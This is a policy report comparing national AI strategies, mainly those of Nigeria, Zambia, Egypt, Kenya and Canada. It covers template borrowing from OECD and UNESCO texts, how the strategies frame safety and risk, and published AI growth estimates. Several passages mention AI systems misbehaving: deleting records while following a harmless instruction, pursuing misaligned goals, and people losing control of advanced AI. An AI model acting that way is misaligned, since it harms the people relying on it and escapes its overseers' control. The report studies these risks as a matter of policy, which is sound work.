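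Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, published in May 2026, scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. Their method compares the text as a whole and doesn't count keywords, so two countries can score alike with different vocabulary. They found four groups:

- **Ethics and regulation:** the largest group, with France, Germany, Canada, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and South Korea.
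- **Growth, climate and data:** the United States, Britain, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Bangladesh and Ethiopia, among others.
- **The economy and public services:** China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia and Peru, among others.
- **Little on any theme:** Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi and the United Arab Emirates.

These groups do not match the usual division of the world into American, European and Chinese models. Antoine and Chalmers conclude that the three models are a poor guide to what strategies emphasise.

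The next table shows how three of the studies describe the same five countries.

| Country | Main theme in the 31-strategy analysis | Denford and colleagues | Antoine and Chalmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Promotion | High on all six elements | Growth, climate and data |
| China | Development | High on data and governance, low on algorithms | The economy and public services |
| India | Promotion | High on data and algorithms | The economy and public services |
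| Sweden | Control | Medium on governance, low on data and industry | Growth, climate and data |
| Germany | Control | High on governance | Ethics and regulation |

The two studies place Germany fairly consistently but differ on India and Sweden. The 31-strategy analysis groups India with the United States and Sweden with Germany, while Antoine and Chalmers group India with China and Sweden with the United States. Some governments had replaced their strategies between the two studies, which could explain part of the difference.

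Bendob compared documents from 11 Arab countries by word frequency, but counted only terms linked to the AI Preparedness Index, a set of scores from the International Monetary Fund. Nine countries fell into one group, with Kuwait and Algeria outside it. The restricted vocabulary makes it hard to interpret this group as a sign of borrowing. Countries that share an emphasis on "digital transformation" would look alike even if their documents had nothing else in common, and a distinctive passage on, say, Arabic-language data might not count. The documents from Algeria, Lebanon and Morocco are digital strategies rather than AI strategies.

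Bendob also found that the less prepared a country was in an area, the more its strategy emphasised that area. The correlation was −0.70 for digital infrastructure, −0.80 for skills and −0.83 for innovation. This could mean that governments adapted their strategies to local needs. But with only 11 countries, a few documents can produce such a pattern. The three digital strategies come from countries near the bottom of the index, and a digital strategy naturally covers digital infrastructure in more depth. Even a real pattern would not rule out template borrowing, because officials following the drafting handbooks would also look for gaps and write plans to fill them.

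### Why some find convergence and others find groups

The two kinds of result are compatible. In the analysis of 31 strategies, every document contained all three themes, but in different proportions. The strategies therefore look alike if a researcher checks only whether each theme is present, but fall into groups if the researcher measures how much space each theme takes up. Faveri and Bhasin looked at whether themes were present, while Antoine and Chalmers did something closer to measuring their space.

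Clustering also exaggerates differences. The program assigns every country to a group, even a country that falls almost on the line between two. Uruguay's strategy was 43% control and 40% development in the 31-strategy topic model, so a slightly different model could have put it in the other group. Labels such as "growth-oriented" make the groups seem more separate than the scores do.

The results also depend on which documents are compared. When the George Mason team looked only at national plans, the United States, Japan and China shared a main topic, largely science and technology. After the team added documents from ministries and agencies, China no longer shared a topic with the other two, whose documents dealt more with consulting the public and other groups. Antoine and Chalmers used the American action plan of 2025 and point out that the shorter legislative recommendations of March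 2026 would have put the United States elsewhere on their map.

National plans may be especially likely to share language because of their audience. The Stimson Center analysis calls them "performative", meaning that they are partly declarations to other countries. A minister who wants to impress foreign investors has a reason to use familiar terms at the front of the plan. A ministry that later writes rules for hospitals has less reason to use them, so comparing only national plans could overstate how similar countries' policies are.

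Differences in method may also explain why some studies found regional groups and others did not. A topic model analyses words, so it picks up vocabulary that neighbouring countries share. Antoine and Chalmers designed their scoring not to depend on vocabulary. If this explanation is right, the regional groups are the better clue to contact between governments, because people who read one another's documents tend to pick up words as well as ideas. But a shared language can also produce regional groups without any contact over AI.

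### From similarity to copying

The strategies share many themes with texts published by the OECD and UNESCO, but this overlap alone does not establish that governments copied from those texts. That conclusion would require the texts to have come before the strategies, and governments to have been unlikely to reach the same themes without them.

The most common themes, such as support for research, do not show that governments borrowed from the OECD's text, because they are older than it and any government might choose them unprompted. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that Canada, China and Finland set the language for later strategies, but they also say that the causes of convergence have not been studied enough. Their warning that governments have less and less room to develop their own approaches is therefore a guess about causes, based on counts of themes.

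Two countries that share several rare commitments are much better candidates for borrowing than two that both support research. The rarity weights that researchers use for words can also be applied to codes. A code found in 71 of 74 strategies would have a weight of about 0.04, while a code found in 15 strategies would have a weight of about 1.6. The published totals don't show which countries share rare commitments.

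The codes can also make documents look more alike. Faveri and Bhasin built their list of codes from patterns they noticed while reading the strategies, so a proposal that only one government made would probably not get its own code. The link Rwanda draws between control over data and its history of violence, for instance, would most likely be coded as data protection.

Studies that group strategies by theme can also miss copying. Suppose two ministries paste the same page of UNESCO's principles into their strategies, then one adds 50 pages on farming and the other adds 50 on finance. A clustering program would probably put them in different groups. Grouping by theme therefore can't prove either that strategies borrowed from each other or a common source, or that they were written independently.

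### The comparison nobody seems to have made

The obvious way to test for template borrowing is to compare the wording of national AI strategies with OECD and UNESCO texts. A limited search found no study that does this. One may exist, particularly in a language other than English, but the main comparisons of strategies don't cite one.

*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) used a topic model to identify 100 themes in eight EU documents, including the AI Act. The researchers also tried the method on UNESCO's Recommendation to check that it worked outside the EU, and they plan to extend it to guidelines from UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe. This would compare themes in the templates, not wording in national strategies. The George Mason team would like to study the influence of the OECD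 and the UN on national strategies. The research on how Nordic documents adopted the European Commission's language did compare national texts with an outside source, but it covered only one region and relied on reading and interviews.

The tools for a direct comparison already exist, and most of the texts are public. The eight strategies from 2017 and 2018 could serve as a control group, because they cannot have copied the Recommendation that the OECD adopted in 2019. If later strategies share many more long phrases with the Recommendation than those eight do, some of the difference is probably due to borrowing. Researchers would need to allow for other sources from the same period, such as the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the EU's expert group also published in 2019. They could not tell from the phrase "trustworthy AI" alone which text a ministry had used.

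A low score for shared wording would not rule out borrowing, since drafters can rephrase what they take. The results would be most useful if reported chapter by chapter. Copied wording is most likely in the lists of ethical principles, where drafters have a respected text available and little reason to change it, and less likely in the plans for farming or hospitals.

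## Assumptions about safety and risk

Even without proof that a government copied a passage, a reader can ask whether the drafters checked the belief behind it. An *unexamined assumption* is a belief that a strategy relies on without local evidence, argument or a stated and checked source. Such assumptions matter a great deal in passages on safety, because drafters who define the danger too narrowly will not assign anyone to deal with the risks they left out.

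### Three tests for an unexamined assumption

An assumption meets the *recurrence* test if it appears in strategies from countries with very different conditions. Zambia is short of AI specialists and research money. Canada has more than 3,500 companies developing AI, and its government says it has one of the world's few builders of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Yet both governments emphasize privacy and bias when they describe AI's risks, according to CIPIT's *Zambia's National AI Strategy* and *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from ISED, the federal industry department. Canada's promise that AI in government will work equally well in English and French does not meet the test, since a country with one official language would have no reason to make it. Recurrence alone is weak evidence of borrowing because people everywhere can lose their privacy.

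A claim passes the *evidence* test if the drafters gave local evidence or a source that supports it. The draft *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) from Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy claims that nations with better and more inclusive AI strategies will use the technology "to win". It cites *A Race to Extinction*, an article that argues, according to its subtitle, that competition between great powers is making AI existentially dangerous. Anyone who compared the article with the claim would probably have noticed the mismatch.

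Kenya's concern about job losses has local evidence behind it. The Government of Kenya's team interviewed officials and development partners, held focus groups and town hall meetings, and ran an online survey. However, the team wrote its interview and discussion guides after reviewing foreign strategies and frameworks, so the questions may have steered people towards risks already in those texts.

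An assumption meets the *persistence* test if it stays in place after the source text or the facts have changed. Nigeria's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR) issued a new version of the country's strategy in September 2025. NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) still lists 13 June 2024 as the access date for its references on AI risk from PwC, KPMG, McKinsey, the World Economic Forum and the US standards institute. The text around them may have changed, so the dates are only a possible sign of persistence.

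Egypt's government changed its approach in the second edition of its strategy. The *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* explains that large models and generative AI had completely changed the industry's path. It makes governance, previously a supporting "enabler", the first of six pillars.

A belief that meets all three tests is probably unexamined, but it can still be true. The tests are about whether anyone checked it.

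### Five strategies since the OECD's revision

The strategies of Nigeria, Zambia, Egypt, Kenya and Canada are a useful sample because they all came out after the OECD revised its safety principle in May 2024, and because their governments have very different resources.

| Strategy | Date | Risks that the drafters name | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (draft) | August 2024 | 25 factors, from job losses and privacy to misaligned goals and "existential risks" | Ethics expert group, ethics assessment, regulator, risk management framework |
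| Zambia | November 2024 | Breaches of privacy, unfairness, discrimination | National AI Council, data protection law |
| Egypt (second edition) | January 2025 | Unethical or unsafe use, in general terms | AI regulation, ethical framework, the beginnings of a regulator |
| Kenya | March 2025 | Job losses, the digital divide, misuse of data, bias, surveillance, cyberattacks, disinformation | Ethical impact assessment, AI risk and safety institute |
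| Canada | June 2026 | Deepfakes, election interference, bias, loss of privacy, cyber and security threats from advanced AI | Privacy and online safety laws, safety institute, product certification |

### Safety as a branch of ethics

Most of these documents discuss safety alongside ethics or as part of it. The two overlap, since a diagnostic tool that works badly for women is both unfair and dangerous, but they require different work. An ethics panel can judge whether a ministry should use software to rank job applicants, but finding out whether the software leaks personal data under attack takes engineers, time and access to the system.

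The main templates encourage combining safety with ethics to different degrees. The OECD gives "robustness, security and safety" its own principle, but its accountability principle lists safety, along with security and privacy, as a human rights matter. UNESCO's Recommendation is entirely about ethics, so its principle on safety and security is part of ethics by definition. Among the general templates that divide AI policy into headings, only BCG and JICA's playbook uses the word "safety" in a heading. The list of risks in the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) opens with biased data and discrimination against women.

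Zimbabwe, which is outside the sample, shows how the practice of grouping safety with ethics can spread. UNESCO supported the drafting of the country's strategy, and its readiness questionnaire informed the work, according to Digital Watch's *Zimbabwe advances AI national strategy with UNESCO support*. The *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030* (2026) lists safety among its ethical considerations, beside privacy, transparency and inclusivity. The link between template and strategy is unusually clear here, although drafters concerned with ethics might have grouped them this way without UNESCO.

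In April 2024, more than 120 people attended a ministry-run workshop in Abuja on Nigeria's AI strategy, and one of its eight groups worked on "Safety and Regulation". None of the five pillars in Nigeria's draft strategy is named after safety. The draft explains how the work of the other seven groups entered the pillars, but the safety group appears only in a diagram. The ethics pillar lists "technical robustness and safety" among ten or so suggested principles. A requirement in the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines has exactly that name, so the phrase very likely came from those guidelines, directly or through another text. The governance pillar does include a plan for managing safety and security risks, and some of the safety group's work may have gone there.

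A second Nigerian passage is stronger evidence that safety can disappear in copying. The drafters recommend the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
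- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

The Nigerian draft lists six and omits "safe". The drafters also changed "harmful bias managed" to "zero negative biases", a standard that no real system could meet. This looks like a slip in paraphrasing, not a decision that safety does not matter in Nigeria. Catching it would have required comparing the two lists, because a reference check would only have confirmed that the source exists and is relevant.

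Canada's strategy is the clearest exception. It calls safety "the most fundamental form of trust" and puts it in the first pillar, with money for technical research and for evaluating AI models. But it includes safety largely because people will not adopt AI they fear. Its main goal is to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034, and it presents trust as the condition for reaching that goal. This gives the government a reason to care about dangers the public can see, such as deepfakes, and less reason to look for dangers that would not affect demand.

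### Misuse by people and misbehaviour by systems

*Misuse* means a person uses an AI system to do harm. *Misbehaviour* means the system does something neither its maker nor its user intended, such as deleting records while carrying out a harmless instruction. Governments can respond to misuse with criminal law, public education and rules for users. Misbehaviour calls for testing before release, monitoring afterwards and a way to stop the system.

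Kenya's strategy treats AI risk mainly as misuse. Its introduction gives automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and unauthorised surveillance as examples of danger, and all three require someone with bad intentions. The Government of Kenya also defines AI in the Kenyan context as "a powerful tool for sustainable development", and a tool normally does harm through the person who uses it.

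The OECD's definition leaves more room for a system to go wrong by itself. Since November 2023 it has covered systems with "explicit or implicit objectives", and the OECD changed it partly because some systems continue to evolve after people start using them. Kenya's strategy does not adopt this definition, though a later chapter comes close by describing systems that make decisions "with minimal human intervention". The strategy also lists bias, a fault in the system itself, among Kenyans' concerns, so it does not assume that all risk comes from users. Its gap is narrower and concerns systems that act on their own.

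The OECD's AI principle on human rights covers intentional and unintentional misuse, and since May 2024 its safety principle has also covered misbehaviour by AI systems. The safety principle calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". Either condition is enough, so an official following the principle could stop a misbehaving system before it hurt anyone.

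*OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* notes that the revision also moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle. A strategy that puts traceability under safety probably follows the 2019 text, either directly or through another document.

None of the five governments clearly took up the new wording, but the evidence is not equally strong for each:

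- **Nigeria:** the wording is missing from the chapters on ethics, governance and risk. The workshop took place in April 2024, a month before the revision, so most of the ideas are probably older than the new text.
- **Zambia:** the government committed itself to aligning with the principles of the OECD, UNESCO and the African Union, according to CIPIT, whose summary includes nothing on stopping a system.
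- **Egypt:** the opening chapters promise "responsible and safe AI" without saying what should happen when a system misbehaves. A rule that specific would fit better in detailed guidance.
- **Kenya:** the chapters on citizens' concerns and the strategy's scope do not include it, ten months after the revision.
- **Canada:** the pillar on protection has nothing equivalent, although Canada is an OECD member and took part in adopting the text. The planned monitoring of AI incidents would help officials learn when a system needs stopping.

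A government that promises to follow the OECD's principles, as Zambia's does, can adopt each revision without rewriting its strategy, provided that its officials consult the current text. This is an advantage over copying the principles, because copied wording doesn't change when the OECD revises the original.

A national strategy could reasonably leave how to stop an AI system to a later law or guideline. The omission is still odd for governments that expect to buy most of their AI from abroad, because the buyer is often the one who needs to stop a system. Even without a domestic AI industry, a health ministry that uses a foreign company's software to sort patients could write a right to suspend the service into the contract, keep the records in a form it controls, and train enough staff to do the sorting by hand.

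### Risk tiers and general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act is the best-known template for sorting AI by risk. It bans a few uses, such as some forms of social scoring, and sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit. It requires makers of chatbots to tell people they are dealing with a machine, and leaves most other uses alone. Sorting by risk works well for software with one purpose, because a regulator can tell which tier a program that scores loan applications belongs in.

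The same general-purpose model can help a pupil with homework, draft a legal letter and find weaknesses in a company's network, so its risk tier would depend on what each user did with it. By the time a regulator had classified these uses, the developer would already have made the decisions about training data, testing and safeguards that affect all of them.

The EU's legislators recognised the problem after ChatGPT appeared and added separate rules for general-purpose models. Makers must document these models, and if a model poses a "systemic risk", they must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A government that borrows the tiers without these rules has taken only part of the template.

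Adaramola's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* names Angola, Egypt, Kenya and Morocco as countries that have taken positions similar to the EU's since the AI Act. That alone does not show whether they would include general-purpose models in their rules, and a national strategy may not be the place to settle that question.

Nigeria's draft has no formal tiers, but its use-based approach can still miss some uses of AI. Its ethics assessment would examine AI projects before deployment, and its regulator would review "use cases" across organisations. A hospital's purchase of a diagnostic system would count as a project, but if its doctors began consulting a free chatbot on their own phones, there would be no proposed project for the regulator to examine. The draft also relies on NIST's general framework from January 2023. NIST published a companion document on generative AI in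 July 2024, a few weeks before the draft, but the risk references in the September 2025 version still cite the earlier text.

The assumption that rules should be based on how AI is used is especially ill-suited to plans to build models. Egypt's government wants a "national foundational model" as a basis for its industry and for regional cooperation, and Kenya wants to lead Africa in developing models. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others adapt. If Egypt builds one, its own officials will decide how to train and test it, and rules based on use do not cover those decisions.

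The five strategies are only indirect evidence that their drafters believed risk tiers were enough. None of the passages on risk contains an argument for sorting by use over other methods, which is the kind of omission the evidence test is meant to detect. A fair judgement would have to wait for the laws that follow.

### Severe risks and the countries that build frontier models

*Severe risks* here are those that could cause harm on a very large scale, such as people losing control of advanced AI systems or criminals using them to make biological weapons. The templates do not support leaving these risks to the United States, China and a few others, though a government without a frontier developer might naturally do so. The OECD's safety principle applies to all AI systems, and its definition of those responsible includes organisations that "deploy or operate" them. Kenya and Nigeria also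 signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British AI summit in November 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU warned that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm.

The assumption probably comes less from copied wording than from a reasonable sense of who has the money and the specialists. Few drafters would state it openly, so it is easier to test by looking at what governments plan to do than at what they write.

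Nigeria's draft is the most surprising in the sample because its 25 risk factors include "existential risks", an AI arms race, "value alignment risk" and "goal alignment risk", the danger that a system pursues something other than what people want. The list is longer because it borrows from PwC, KPMG, McKinsey, the World Economic Forum and NIST. PwC's scheme was partly for companies that want a competitive advantage from AI, which explains why the same table lists existential risks and "Unable to quantify ROI" (return on investment).

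The borrowed risks did not lead to action, however. The drafters plot them on a chart by probability and impact without explaining the scores. A separate table includes mitigation plans, but only for risks to carrying out the strategy: a funding shortfall, a lack of skilled workers, ethical concerns, data breaches, slow adoption by companies and rapid technological change. Only ethical concerns receive the highest rating, "extreme". The drafters define them as public distrust caused by problems such as bias and privacy violations, so a biased system would pose no risk under this definition if nobody noticed the bias.

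The planned risk management framework could eventually address misaligned goals. Until someone writes it, Nigeria's strategy makes nobody responsible for the severe risks it copied from a template.

Canada has gone furthest towards concrete measures. Its government promises $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which will track emerging risks and evaluate models, and plans to work with frontier companies on cyber and national security threats from advanced AI. In *Six key takeaways from Canada's AI strategy*, the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank, compares this funding unfavourably with the £100 million Britain spent launching its institute. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Canada's money expands an institute that already exists.

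Even in Canada, the largest fears about AI appear mainly as a problem of public opinion. ISED cites a survey in which half of Canadians regarded AI as a threat to humanity, treats this as evidence of low trust, and concludes that low trust and low literacy are holding back adoption. It does not consider whether those fears might be justified. Yet on the same page it names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as proof of Canada's research strength, and both men have warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI.

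The strategy contains no evidence that Canadians who know more about AI fear it less, and Hinton and Bengio are counterexamples. Training might well reassure people who fear AI because they know little about it.

Kenya's AI strategy presents local development as protection against the harmful effects of foreign systems, which might not suit Kenyan values or conditions. Local development is a sensible response to a model that misunderstands Swahili, but it does little about a foreign model that helps an attacker break into a Kenyan bank, since the attacker can use that model whatever Kenya builds. Defending the bank depends more on good security and on early warning from those who test the model.

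Some governments that do not lead in building models have begun to act on this. Germany announced a national AI security institute in response to the cyber risk from frontier models, according to the Public Policy Forum. Germany is far richer than Kenya or Zambia, but its decision shows that a government can treat severe risks as its responsibility even when the leading developers are in other countries.

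### How many strategies mention severe risks

The best-known comparisons of strategies do not show how common these omissions are. Faveri and Bhasin give totals for ethical use and national security, but these do not show how many governments considered losing control of AI. Safety is not one of Antoine and Chalmers's eight themes. An omission shared by most governments is harder to see when the categories are based on what strategies usually contain.

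Counting the strategies that address severe risks would need careful rules. A keyword search would find "control" in Kenya's concern about people losing control of their personal information, "existential" in Nigeria's table, and "threat to humanity" in Canada's opinion survey. All three would look like attention to severe risks, but none of these passages leads to a measure against them. It would be better to publish two totals, one for strategies that mention such a risk and another for those that give somebody a task, a budget or a deadline for dealing with it. Based on the risk passages of the five strategies here, Nigeria would count towards the first total for loss of control, and Canada would count towards the second for serious misuse because of its work with frontier companies.

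The *International AI Safety Report 2026* provides a suitable list of risks to check national strategies against. Bengio chaired the report, which a large international group of experts wrote with the backing of about thirty governments. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons; malfunctions, such as unreliable answers and loss of control; and systemic risks, which are wider effects on society such as changes to the labour market.

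Of the risks on this list, the five strategies cover systemic risks best, particularly job losses. They cover some malicious use, mostly fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks, and give malfunctions other than bias the least attention. A sample of five cannot represent 95 strategies, and four of the five governments belong to the African Union, which adopted its own strategy in July 2024.

Egypt's later guidance comes much closer to the report. The *National Guidelines for Trustworthy and Responsible AI* (2026), a handbook for those who build and use AI in Egypt, aims to curb "malicious, malfunction, and systemic risks". These three categories match the safety report's, which were already in its first edition in January 2025, so the drafters very probably took them from there. If so, borrowing a template widened a government's view of risk. Egypt's case also suggests that reading only the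 strategies can make governments look less attentive to risk than they are, because detailed safety rules often come later in other documents.

### The case for putting bias, privacy and exclusion first

Defenders of the usual list argue, with good reason, that a country with little AI development already faces harm from bias, privacy violations and exclusion. Lenders may use software that misjudges people who have no formal credit history, foreign companies may collect personal data with little oversight, and people without internet access may lose services that move online. Severe risks are less certain, and a small ministry can do little to prevent them. A ministry in Zambia, for instance, can enforce the country's data protection law against a local bank but cannot inspect a model in California.

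If a ministry has five people working on AI, assigning one to study loss of control could leave nobody to check the government's own systems. Britain, Canada and others already test frontier models, and repeating their work in Nairobi would waste money. On this view, the order of the list reflects a sensible division of labour.

This argument is a better reason for ranking severe risks lower than for leaving them out. A government can put privacy first and still include one sentence on who may switch off a public AI system, or name an official to receive warnings from foreign safety institutes. These measures cost little, and they matter most to a country that depends on models developed elsewhere. Drafters who explained why they postponed the rest would also have examined the assumption, even if readers disagreed with them.

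The reply also assumes that the usual list came from local needs. In Zambia the evidence for that is mixed. Nyakundi and Chetty (2025), in *Decoding Zambia's National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens*, found that the government consulted many groups but did not meaningfully include marginalised people. A strategy that makes fairness a priority without hearing from the people most likely to be treated unfairly may have borrowed that priority as well. Its drafters may then know that exclusion is a risk without knowing who is excluded, from what, or what would help.

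Kenya's consultation was broader, but action on its list of ethical concerns has been slow. Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies* cites the country's very low score for government action, 4.68, in the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI. The score predates the strategy, so it is a baseline for judging progress. If the government argues that it set aside severe risks to focus on bias and privacy, that score should rise.

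Zambia may soon provide a better test. Its strategy runs only to 2026, and the Lusaka Times (2026) reported in June that UNESCO had chosen the country to pilot a revised readiness questionnaire. The template and the strategy will therefore change at about the same time. If the next strategy repeats the current list of risks without giving reasons, its drafters will probably have carried the assumptions over unchecked. If they rank the risks and explain why privacy comes before losing control of a system, readers can judge whether they were right.

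## Assumptions about capability, growth and competition

Drafters can adopt beliefs without checking them on subjects other than safety. A national AI strategy also rests on views about how capable AI will become, how much it will add to the economy, whether countries are racing one another, and what a country needs in order to benefit. All four views come from outside the strategies, and the people who first proposed them usually attached conditions that later drafters left out.

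### AI as a narrow tool

In October 2016 a White House committee published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It distinguished narrow AI, which handles a specific task such as translation, from general AI, which would match people across all mental work. The committee agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. In its 2018 strategy, Germany's government similarly distinguished "strong" AI, with intellectual abilities equal to or beyond a person's, from "weak" AI, which solves specific problems, and based its plans on the weak kind.

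Both governments stated the belief openly, and the American committee supported it by arguing that the right policies for the next few years would be almost the same whether or not the long-term fears were justified. It also recommended that officials watch for milestones in AI research and report on them, so the government would have some warning if the forecast began to fail.

Ten years later, the line between narrow and general systems is much harder to draw. According to the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, AI has moved in a few years from making predictions to generating content and then to carrying out complex tasks by itself. Between 2021 and 2024, it went from well below the best people in competition mathematics to level with them. The same model can now translate a letter, write software and plan the steps of a long job, so the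 German category of "weak" AI does not describe it well.

Expert forecasts have shortened too. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. In late 2026 forecasters still disagree by more than a decade. Some expect AI to match the best human researchers within a year or two, and others expect the full automation of work around 2040 or later. "At least decades" from 2016 means 2036 at the earliest, so the committee could still be right, but a government can no longer treat its view as the consensus.

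A country that adopts an up-to-date definition of AI still has to decide how much capability to plan for. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The 2023 revision, which made clear that generative AI counts, also dropped "human-defined". The new wording covers both a spam filter and an agent that runs a company's accounts. That breadth suits a law, which may have to apply to both.

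The term "general-purpose technology", which Nigeria's drafters use, can also mislead. Economists apply it to inventions such as electricity that spread through the whole economy, keep improving and lead to other inventions. AI could fit this definition even if every AI system were narrow.

The *Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025–2030* (Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy, 2025), in the draft that officials circulated in January 2025, defines AI as a tool for development. Its glossary was up to date with the products of 2024, with entries for large language models, small language models and generative AI. It has no entry for AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of steps, although the strategy runs until 2030.

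A government's beliefs about what AI can do affect which workers it expects to help. The Kenyan draft reports fears of job losses in manufacturing, agriculture and services, which fits an older picture of automation. Two chapters later, it cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that high-skilled roles in rich countries are at greater risk. The drafters do not reconcile the two. Zambia's technology minister, Felix Mutati, promised that AI had come to enhance people's work, not take their jobs, CDO Magazine reported.

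The World Bank's figures partly support Mutati. Generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries, and could assist with another 16.2%. But the threatened jobs include call-centre and back-office work, which several developing countries have relied on for growth. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025.

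The narrow view of AI is still adequate for a good deal of public spending. Governments in lower-income countries overwhelmingly use predictive systems, for purposes such as early warnings and mapping. Nuru, a phone app that diagnoses diseased leaves, has outperformed agricultural advisers and works offline. A ministry deciding whether to buy such an app needs to know whether it works on local crops, and forecasts of general AI would not help it decide.

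The assumption does more damage when a government bases its plans for schools, service exports or its own use of AI agents on it. Of the governments in this sample, Egypt's most clearly revised its view, in the second edition of its strategy.

### Trillions of dollars by 2030

In 2017 PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, calculated that AI could make the world economy up to 14%, or $15.7 trillion, larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be. Its economists scored nearly 300 uses of AI on measures such as time saved and product improvement. They then estimated how much AI would raise productivity in each industry, and fed the results into a model of how firms, households and governments in different regions respond to one another. Higher productivity accounted for $6.6 trillion of the estimate, and the other $9.1 trillion came from people buying more because products were better or more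 closely tailored to them.

PwC described the sum as the potential size of a prize and warned against reading it as a growth forecast. Economies have always grown partly by replacing old technologies with new ones, so some of AI's contribution might only keep growth at its usual rate.

McKinsey's research institute estimated in 2018 that AI could add $13 trillion to global output by 2030, a gain of about 16%, or 1.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. It assumed that about 70% of companies would adopt at least one of five kinds of AI by then, slowly at first and then faster, and it subtracted the costs of the transition from its estimate.

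Both models are older than ChatGPT, so neither could include the systems that prompted most recent strategies. Later estimates vary enormously. The economist Daron Acemoglu published one of the lowest in 2024, for the United States over ten years:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving = 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

"The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The result depends heavily on the share of tasks that AI affects. Acemoglu took early evidence that AI could help with about 20% of tasks and assumed that companies would find it worthwhile for only 23% of those. More capable and cheaper systems would raise both shares.

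| Estimate | Size of the gain | Place and period | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2017 | 14% of GDP | World, by 2030 | AI raises demand as well as productivity |
| McKinsey, 2018 | 16% of GDP | World, by 2030 | About 70% of companies adopt some AI |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.66% of productivity | United States, ten years | AI affects only 4.6% of tasks |
| World Bank, 2026, most optimistic scenario | 2.4 points of growth a year in advanced economies, 0.8 in developing ones | 2020s | Firms adopt AI widely |

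The World Bank's scenario is the most relevant for Kenya, Nigeria, Zambia and Egypt. Even its most optimistic version projects that developing countries would get a third of the extra growth that rich countries would. The Bank also says that firm evidence of AI speeding up growth is hard to find so far.

Drafters in Kenya and Nigeria both repeat the $15.7 trillion figure, but the details around it have changed. Kenya's draft adds that AI could generate $1.2 trillion in Africa by 2030 and raise the continent's GDP by 5.6%. Both numbers cannot be right for Africa, because $1.2 trillion is 5.6% of about $21 trillion and Africa's whole economy is worth roughly $3 trillion. They match PwC's result for a region that also includes Oceania and the smaller Asian markets. Someone, possibly the author of a text the Kenyan drafters were reading, attributed the whole region's figures to Africa.

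The Nigerian ministry that runs NCAIR made a simpler mistake on its website in August 2023. It split PwC's total into $3 trillion from productivity and $9.1 trillion from new products, which add up to only $12.1 trillion. The first figure should be $6.6 trillion.

Some of the changes turned a warning into good news. McKinsey expected leading countries to gain 20 to 25% and developing countries only 5 to 15%, and cautioned that AI could widen the gap between them. The 2024 draft of the strategy that NCAIR later revised presents the developing countries' gain as a "great opportunity to capture as much as 15 percent". The draft also cites a 2020 study in *Nature Communications* which found that AI could help achieve 134 of the UN's development targets, but omits the study's finding that AI could hinder 59 of them.

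Other figures measure different things. The ministry's website cites an International Finance Corporation projection that AI could add $234 billion to Africa's GDP by 2030, while GSMA (2024), the mobile operators' association, wrote of almost $3 trillion in potential value for the continent, more than 12 times as much. In Zambia, a senior official cited projections that the global AI market could exceed $5 billion in 2026, according to the Lusaka Times' *RAM 2.0 consultation to guide ethical, inclusive AI for economic growth* (2026). The largest American AI companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure this year, so the official or the newspaper probably gave a figure that was far too low.

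Drafters have a case for using these totals. A finance ministry is unlikely to support a strategy without some idea of how large the benefit would be, and few organisations have published figures for every region. No project in Kenya's strategy would obviously change if the total were $8 trillion instead of $15.7 trillion. Nigeria's drafters also examined the claim to some extent. They repeated PwC's warning that developing countries would gain less because they adopt AI more slowly, and wrote that "potential gains are one thing, and realised gains are quite another".

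*AI in Nigeria*, a later PwC paper for policymakers and companies, still repeats the $15.7 trillion figure and includes a message from Bosun Tijani, the minister behind the strategy. A reader could easily take the ministry and the firm for two separate sources of the figure, although it comes only from PwC.

Smaller, local figures are easier to check. Nigeria's government wants AI to help add $15 billion to the economy by 2030. Femi's *Nigeria Eyes $15bn Boost With AI-focused Economic Strategy* links this goal to recent work by Google. Canada has a target for business use of AI, which officials can survey every year. A ministry could also start from measured results, such as those from Ghana, where a maths tutor that works by text message produced nearly a year's extra learning in eight months for about five dollars a pupil.

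### The race to lead

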